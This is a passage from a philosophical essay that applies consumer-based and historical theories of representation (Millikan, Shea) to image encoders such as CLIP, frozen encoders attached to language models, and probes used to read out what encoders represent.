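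The melanoma images may be different. If photographs of skin lesions in ordinary use never have a diagnosis written on them, a number that records written words carries no information about the skin. On Shea's requirement, it therefore does not represent the lesion as benign, even when it leads the program to output "benign". The output is false, but the number is better described as misused than as a false representation of the lesion. A theory based only on the consumer could not distinguish misuse from false representation here.

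As with Millikan's reply about infected flies, a lot depends on how much information is enough. If only 5 of the 400 photographs with the word showed an iPod, the probability would be 1.25 per cent, still more than 12 times the usual rate. A defender of Shea's requirement could say that the information must help explain why the consumer succeeds, and that such a weak connection would explain little. That seems sensible, but it does not set an exact threshold.

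### A consumer attached after training

The systems with frozen encoders only half meet Millikan's requirement that selection or learning fit the producer and the consumer to each other. Training adjusted the translating network so that the language model could use CLIP's lists, but it did not adjust CLIP, so the language model's use of those lists doesn't explain any of CLIP's weights.

A historical theorist could say that CLIP's states keep whatever content they had before, perhaps something about captions, and that only the translating network's output has content that suits the language model. This fits the historical view, since training shaped that output through its effect on the answers. But it treats CLIP as outside the new system, even though the system cannot receive any image without it.

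The engineers' choice of encoder provides another kind of history. If they try several encoders and keep CLIP because the language model answers better with it, they have selected CLIP as a whole for its downstream effects, like the farmer who keeps the best of five wolf alarms. Fu and colleagues note that such rankings have already led some researchers to favour training encoders the way CLIP was trained. Their own results show that a ranking depends heavily on the consumer. DINOv2 did best on five of the six tasks in direct readouts, but the language model connected to it did not do best on any. If selection of this kind gives CLIP's states a function, that function is to carry the information the language model already uses, which would not include much about nearness.

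Training an image encoder together with the rest of a system does not guarantee that the system will use the encoder's output well. Fu and colleagues also tested InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, three widely used systems whose makers had adjusted the encoder along with the other parts. Direct readouts from these encoders still generally did better than the systems' own answers.

If engineers later train the language model to judge nearness and leave CLIP frozen, the language model starts using a CLIP state for this new purpose. On a consumer-based theory, that state may then come to represent nearness, although CLIP computes exactly what it did before. Baker and colleagues describe a comparable change in the brain, where a region that may have evolved to represent faces and objects comes to represent written words when people learn to read. Unlike the frozen encoder, though, that region presumably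 changes as people learn.

A probe is also a consumer, attached after the encoder is trained, which creates a problem for anyone who uses probes to discover what the encoder already represented. If training creates functions, then training the readout to estimate distances from CLIP's output gave it that function. On a consumer-based theory, the output then represents nearness for the readout, partly because the researchers attached it. They can still ask whether the language model uses the same information, but they have to specify which consumer they mean. Given the same output, the language model answers much as it would if the image were blank.
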